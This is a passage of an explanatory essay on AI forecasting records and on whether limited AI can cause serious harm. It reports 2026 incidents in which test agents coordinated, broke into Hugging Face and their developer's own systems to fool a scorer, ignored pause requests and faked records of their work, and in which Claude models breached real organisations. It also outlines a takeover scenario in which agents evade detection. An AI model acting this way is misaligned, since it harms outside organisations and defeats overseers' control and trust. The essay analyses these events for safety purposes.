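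They also distinguish grind from insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long a lot of routine work will take, and even video games, which involve a lot of creative design, usually come out reasonably close to the planned date. But nobody is good at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close to being proved because it had been open for so long. That was a sensible guess in 2012, but no one in 2020 could have predicted from the problem's first 161 years that it would stay open for only about six more.

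Forecasters on both sides rely on assumptions they cannot know to be true. Those who predict that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assume that the remaining work requires effort but no new insight. To predict that language models will stall, a forecaster has to assume that some necessary insight is missing and that nobody will have it soon.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts about the near future can be scored sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some experts and some superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction). By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's results on tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

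| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. This result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were careless, since an event with a probability of 2.3 percent should still happen about once in 43 tries. But they were surprised in the same direction four times, which is harder to excuse.

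On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the questions were independent. But a single mistake, underestimating language models, would be enough to get all four wrong, so the evidence is much weaker.

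The superforecasters could also be too optimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts had expected $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly. Still, the result is a reason to doubt confident predictions that AI progress will stop within a year or two, because they depart from the trend.

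The tournament is much less informative about catastrophe. Participants who made accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than the others. Sceptics therefore can't use the tournament to dismiss the worried experts as bad forecasters, but the Olympiad result doesn't show that those experts are right about extinction.

### Marcus's wall

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which argued that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns, that neural networks would remain unreliable, and that progress would require the hybrid systems he still favours. The title was wrong as a forecast that progress was about to stall. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that, and time horizons have since grown greatly.

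The article itself was more accurate, since language models still state falsehoods and scaling was not the only source of the later progress. Readers could have learned something useful from it about what models would be bad at, but anyone who took it as a reason not to prepare for better models would have been proved wrong within a year.

Marcus has also made forecasts that are easier to check. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AI would pass several tests by 2029. One was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and another was turning ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can verify. The autumn's work in Lean suggests that AI is close to passing the second, but the cooking test looks much further off.

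### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

On the other side, the most admired forecaster is Daniel Kokotajlo, who in August 2021 wrote a year-by-year story, "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that someone who didn't know its date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. But US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI that played the negotiation game Diplomacy well both came about two years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he described did not appear. Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, but Williams, who is more sceptical, also thinks the 2021 story held up surprisingly well.

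We remember this scenario because its predictions held up well. If 200 people had written one and each had a 5 percent chance of looking prescient by luck, about ten would have looked prescient. His second scenario, *AI 2027*, written with colleagues in April 2025, is a fairer test because he was already well known when he published it. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027.

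*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by Kokotajlo's own AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging the same predictions another way gives 75 or 84 percent. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, but AI was speeding up research less than the forecasters had expected.

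Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, also fell short of the forecasts. The scenario predicted 85 percent by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5. Other forecasters, in a survey, expected 88 percent by the end of the year, and the result was 81. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI found their reasoning sound and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90. Faulty tests may explain part of the gap. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct answers. Those flawed problems make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark.

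Kokotajlo and his colleagues then moved their dates later. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, he said their estimates were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the central dates of their December 2025 model as May 2031 for AI that can do almost all programming and July 2034 for superintelligence.

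In 2026 the forecast dates became earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report on Anthropic in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting fast AI progress, had given such an acceleration only about a 4 percent chance.

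That calculation depends on METR's uncertain estimate and tests only one part of the scenario. Naam looks at another part and finds the scenario far ahead of events. In the scenario, AI can by now complete tasks that would take people months. He says those tasks are over 100 times longer than the ones AI can reliably do inside OpenAI and Google. A grader could therefore find *AI 2027* early or late, depending on whether they look at how fast models improve or at the work models finish unaided.

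### Current forecasts

Forecasts for general AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently. Lifland and colleagues use two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

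The AGI question on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, is about a single system that can pass a long Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses a stricter definition, under which AI must do better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

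| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| The same | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including the robot | Median of October 2032 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; median of 2050 if it comes by then |

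The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and its median view gives a 20 percent chance that it doesn't. Someone who held both views would therefore give AGI only a 40 percent chance by 2050. But the panel answered before the autumn's proofs and METR's report, and the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

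At the end of 2024, Metaculus users gave general AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2031. By February 2026 the date had moved to 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, and by July it had moved slightly earlier.

Critics of the November forecast accept some of its premises. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirms METR's findings. But in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where useful data may be slow to collect. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and thinks some people are overreacting to a report that should not have surprised them.

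### Choosing which failures to remember

Sceptics can make forecasters of AGI look foolish by quoting Simon, Minsky and Moravec, and believers can do the same to sceptics with LeCun's table and the Olympiad. Both lists are accurate, but each omits the other side's examples and less quotable forecasts, such as those in Michie's survey. The tournament is better evidence because the organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers and reported all the results, including the less interesting ones about hydrogen.

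Sceptics also have a good record that is easy to overlook. Anyone who said in any decade since the 1950s that AGI would not arrive in that decade was right, and the same will be true of the 2020s unless AGI arrives within about three years. The difficulty is in turning this run of successes into a probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance of something that has never happened before, puts the chance of no AGI in the next *m* years after *n* years without it at

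(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If we count 70 years without AGI since the Dartmouth workshop, the chance of no AGI in the next ten years is 71/81, so the chance that it arrives is about 12 percent. This estimate is crude, because it treats 1960 and 2026 alike and ignores everything else known about AI. But it gives full weight to the sceptics' record, and the chance is still not close to zero.

A poor forecasting record doesn't make an early arrival of AGI unlikely either. Suppose someone expects AGI in 2050 and her errors follow a bell curve. If she thinks her typical error (one standard deviation) is 5 years, she should give AGI about a 0.1 percent chance of arriving before 2035. If she decides from the record that 15 years is more realistic, the chance rises to about 16 percent. The chance that AGI arrives after 2065 rises by the same amount, so the same doubt should also make people less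 confident that AGI will arrive in 2027.

Lowering Laplace's 12 percent to 0.1 percent for the next decade would require evidence about 140 times as likely if AGI is more than ten years away as if it is closer. The failures of past optimists don't count as such evidence, because the 12 percent already reflects them. The evidence would have to come from an argument about AI itself, such as a sound proof that machines can't match people.

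## Whether limited systems can do serious harm

A limit on AI capability protects people only if it is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and that level depends on how the harm happens. In misuse, a person uses a system to do harm deliberately. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but a system makes a mistake or does something destructive during an ordinary job. A system might also pursue its own aims against people's wishes, which is what most people mean by an AI takeover. A takeover would require far more ability than an accident, since even a very simple program can delete a hospital's records.

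Whether limited systems can do serious harm also depends on how much harm counts as serious. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. That is a reasonable threshold for a catastrophe, but a stolen database or a week-long hospital shutdown is serious too.

### Why a hostile system might fail

The best argument that limits on AI capability are reassuring concerns takeover. In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued that almost no AGI (here, roughly a system that can do everything a person can) could defeat humanity, at least early on, even if some tried.

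All people have mental flaws and all complicated programs have bugs, so titotal expects AGI to be flawed too. Developers will remove the flaws that affect a system's work and miss many of the others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, which did not make him worse at chess. An AI that is excellent at writing software might likewise have absurd ideas about how armies work.

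A takeover plan would also contain steps that nobody can work out by thought alone. No system, however clever, could reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a record of his chats, because the record probably doesn't contain enough information. Other steps take too much calculation. Physicists, for example, can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for more than a few atoms, so they approximate and check the results by experiment. A system that needed a new weapon would have to experiment too, which would take time and might attract attention.

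Hostile systems might also have to act too early. If a developer is about to replace a model, the model may rebel at once despite poor odds, because it won't get a better chance. When it fails, people learn how the attack worked, watch later systems more closely and spend more on safety. In titotal's view, this could happen several times, and each failed rebellion would make the next one harder.

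This is a good argument against expecting the first hostile AGI to win easily, but a weaker description of how companies train AI. Companies want systems that can plan, persuade, find security flaws and manage other systems, all of which would help in a takeover. Fischer's odd beliefs didn't hurt his chess because chess has nothing to do with politics, but running a large organisation does. The systems most likely to rebel and fail are those clever enough to plan a rebellion but not to see that it won't work, and developers might pass through that stage quickly.

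Even if titotal is right about takeover, the argument doesn't rule out lesser harms, including a great deal of death and destruction on the way to safe AI. In titotal's view, malicious people using AI are a much greater threat than AI acting alone.

### Novices in a laboratory

The danger of misuse depends on how much a system adds to what people could do without it. For biology, the best evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best language models of summer 2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its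 genetic sequence, and used a kind of virus that isn't known to cause disease.

In an eight-week study, four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. This supports the view that present systems are too limited to matter. Models of that period beat experts on written biology tests, yet they didn't noticeably help beginners finish the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the people with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them.

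But nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion, and two more among the people with AI would have put their group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, with success so rare, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for almost every intermediate step, more people reached it with AI than without.

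The trial was easier in some ways than a terrorist's task would be, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks, some of them simplified. In other ways it understates the danger, because a terrorist group might include a trained biologist and the models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. It is fairly good evidence that a chatbot of 2025 did not give a beginner the skills of a virologist, but we can't infer much from it about what a trained group could do with a model of late 2026.

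### The breaches of 2026

The evidence from cybersecurity is much stronger, because AI systems broke into real organisations in 2026 without anybody asking them to.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents (separate running copies of a model), which were meant to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) established that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

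The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's products and customer data were unaffected, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

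The agents did all this to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon discovered how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected a scorer to check how they had produced them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

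OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest case dated from April and that all three models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing.

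Anthropic found its three cases among more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That is about one in 47,000. The runs were tests of hacking, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But a million runs at the same rate would produce about 21 break-ins, so even a rare accident will happen often if developers run enough agents.

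Controlled tests show similar ability. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended network.

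### Accident or intention

Anthropic's three cases were accidents, since the models thought they were attacking practice targets. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised and then carried on. More than 90 percent of the agents using the message board at the time soon joined the attack. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

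The agents had an aim nobody had given them, though it was only a distorted version of their assigned task. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". Nobody deliberately built a desire for control into these agents, but they sought passwords and administrator rights because these were useful for cheating on the test. This is a small example of what Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted.

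The attack also counts against part of titotal's argument, because it shows that a flaw can make a system less effective and more destructive at the same time. The agents were flawed in much the way titotal describes. They had a false belief about the scorer, ruined one another's work and ignored requests to pause. They still got into Hugging Face, and the false belief kept them attacking after they already had the answers.

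### From a breach to a catastrophe

There are no deaths or injuries in any of these accounts, so the breaches were far less serious than what Cappelen and colleagues mean by a failure. The agents also relied on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded when many of their runs ended.

Cotra, one of the investigators, was still badly shaken. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compared the attack with the cheating by single agents known six months earlier, and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the scenario she imagines, agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company and disable the systems that should detect them. They then recruit newer models and gradually control more of the company as its staff hand work over to AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same models. She expects agents to be capable of the first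 step within about six months.

Nobody has a way to measure partial progress toward a takeover, and the later steps require people to keep missing what is happening for a long time. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents may have been trying very hard to complete a task. That explanation fits the evidence about as well as the idea that they went rogue, but it isn't very comforting, because people will keep giving AI difficult tasks.

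Misuse may lead more directly to a large disaster. The NotPetya malware of 2017 had no intelligence, and the White House estimated that it caused about $10 billion in damage. OpenAI expects that many other models, including some that anyone can download, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its agents. A criminal or a hostile government could then use such agents to cause harm deliberately.

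The probability *p* in the earlier inequality is already 1 for harm on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, because such harm has happened. Whether to take precautions against it depends only on how much they cost and how well they work. If further attacks of this kind would cost the world $10 billion, a precaution that prevented a tenth of the damage would be worth up to $1 billion, even to someone who was certain that AI would never improve again. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that limited systems can cause a catastrophe. But limits on capability would make all precautions unnecessary only if they were low enough to prevent serious harm too, and AI has already passed that level.

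### Whether failures teach

Titotal's argument depends heavily on what people do after a failure. Suppose that each hostile attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. If people learn nothing, or if AI improves as fast as they learn, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

If each failure instead halves the chance for the next attempt, the total chance stays below 19 percent however many attempts follow.

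In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had several warnings before it learned anything.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | Leaders who later handle the July outage don't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about suspicious activity | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
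| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared system | OpenAI rebuilds the system, removes exposed credentials and resumes testing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | OpenAI doesn't yet know that its agents are responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins to stop the tests and traces the attack the next day |

Training had meanwhile made the problem worse. OpenAI found that agents sometimes received a reward after getting around the rules of a task. This made them more likely to do it again, and the models learned from these failures before the staff did.

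The response after July was much better. Besides the pauses, OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning that its more capable models write out during training and tests with tools. After a very serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

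Some of these precautions already existed. OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in question. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. This is the company's estimate of its own safeguards, but it suggests that a fairly easy precaution could have removed much of the risk.

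In September an agent got around its restrictions, so OpenAI hadn't fixed everything, but the company reacted far more firmly than it had in June.

The industry as a whole has learned less reliably. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had identified the breaches about a day later, which suggests it could have found the first one months earlier if it had looked. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies.

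The Hugging Face investigation fell far short of a proper accident inquiry. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not evaluate OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies. Because there were more than a million message-board entries, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law might have to force companies to accept independent inquiries. Governments have also begun to take an interest. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

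People also learn only from the failures they notice. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the automated scorer. Cotra worries that later agents will try to fool people, so this may be the last clear warning. A simpler problem is that developers fix only the misbehaviour they can see, so a model that misbehaves in ways they can't see will pass their tests. A long period without incidents could therefore mean either that AI has become safe or that its failures have become harder to detect.

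### Whether precautions only postpone failure

Cappelen and colleagues worry about successful precautions for a different reason. Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for chalk when she is four feet up, a friend who hands it to her will help her climb higher, and she will fall further. They think AI safety may work in the same way:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
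2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

It follows that nobody should take safety measures against this kind of failure. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and invite people to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions that don't make the thing more dangerous later, such as sterilising surgical instruments.

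Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure now would kill 10,000 people and the toll doubles with each generation of AI. If safety measures delay the first failure by three generations, it would kill 80,000.

An optimist can reject the first premise by saying that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety measures depend on fallible people and near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stay level on average, one bad period is enough to cause a disaster. In this example, safety measures are better than doing nothing only if they have more than an 87.5 percent chance of preventing failure forever. With a 50 percent chance, they would still leave 40,000 expected deaths.

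Another reply is that people can limit the damage, so a later failure need not be worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures both help prevent a failure and limit its damage, just as handles on a cliff make a climber less likely to fall and provide something to grab during a fall. But they doubt that anyone could contain a failure of extremely powerful AI.

The most convincing objection is that the argument counts only the first failure. A failure that kills 10,000 people doesn't necessarily stop AI development. If developers carry on without safety measures, AI may fail in each of the next three generations too, and the total is

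10,000 + 20,000 + 40,000 + 80,000 = 150,000

With safety measures it is 80,000. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. They agree that we should save it, although the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. They answer that later AI disasters are less certain than the attacks on the town and the city, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. But then an early disaster would help by leading people to adopt more safety measures, which the main argument is against taking.

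An early disaster could also help by ending AI development. The Hugging Face attack gives little reason to expect a small failure to do this, since OpenAI began releasing a more capable model less than two months later. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would presumably have a greater effect, but it would be a terrible way to bring about a halt that governments could agree to beforehand.

The argument is right that superficial repairs can be dangerous. When OpenAI rebuilt its crashed system in early July, it wiped out the agents' message board and resumed testing. Agents set up a new board the day the repair was finished and were inside Hugging Face's servers three days later. The repair had dealt with a symptom and allowed the test to go on. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more investment and so become dangerous sooner. An assessment of a precaution's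 drawbacks should include that effect.

Neither point helps someone who expects AI to stay limited. The second premise requires AI to keep getting more powerful. If progress stops, a later failure will be no worse than an earlier one. People who expect AI to keep improving and accept the whole argument have a reason to restrict AI itself. Cappelen and colleagues say the consequences could include bans on some kinds of research and limits on hardware, which would be far stricter than the safety measures they question.
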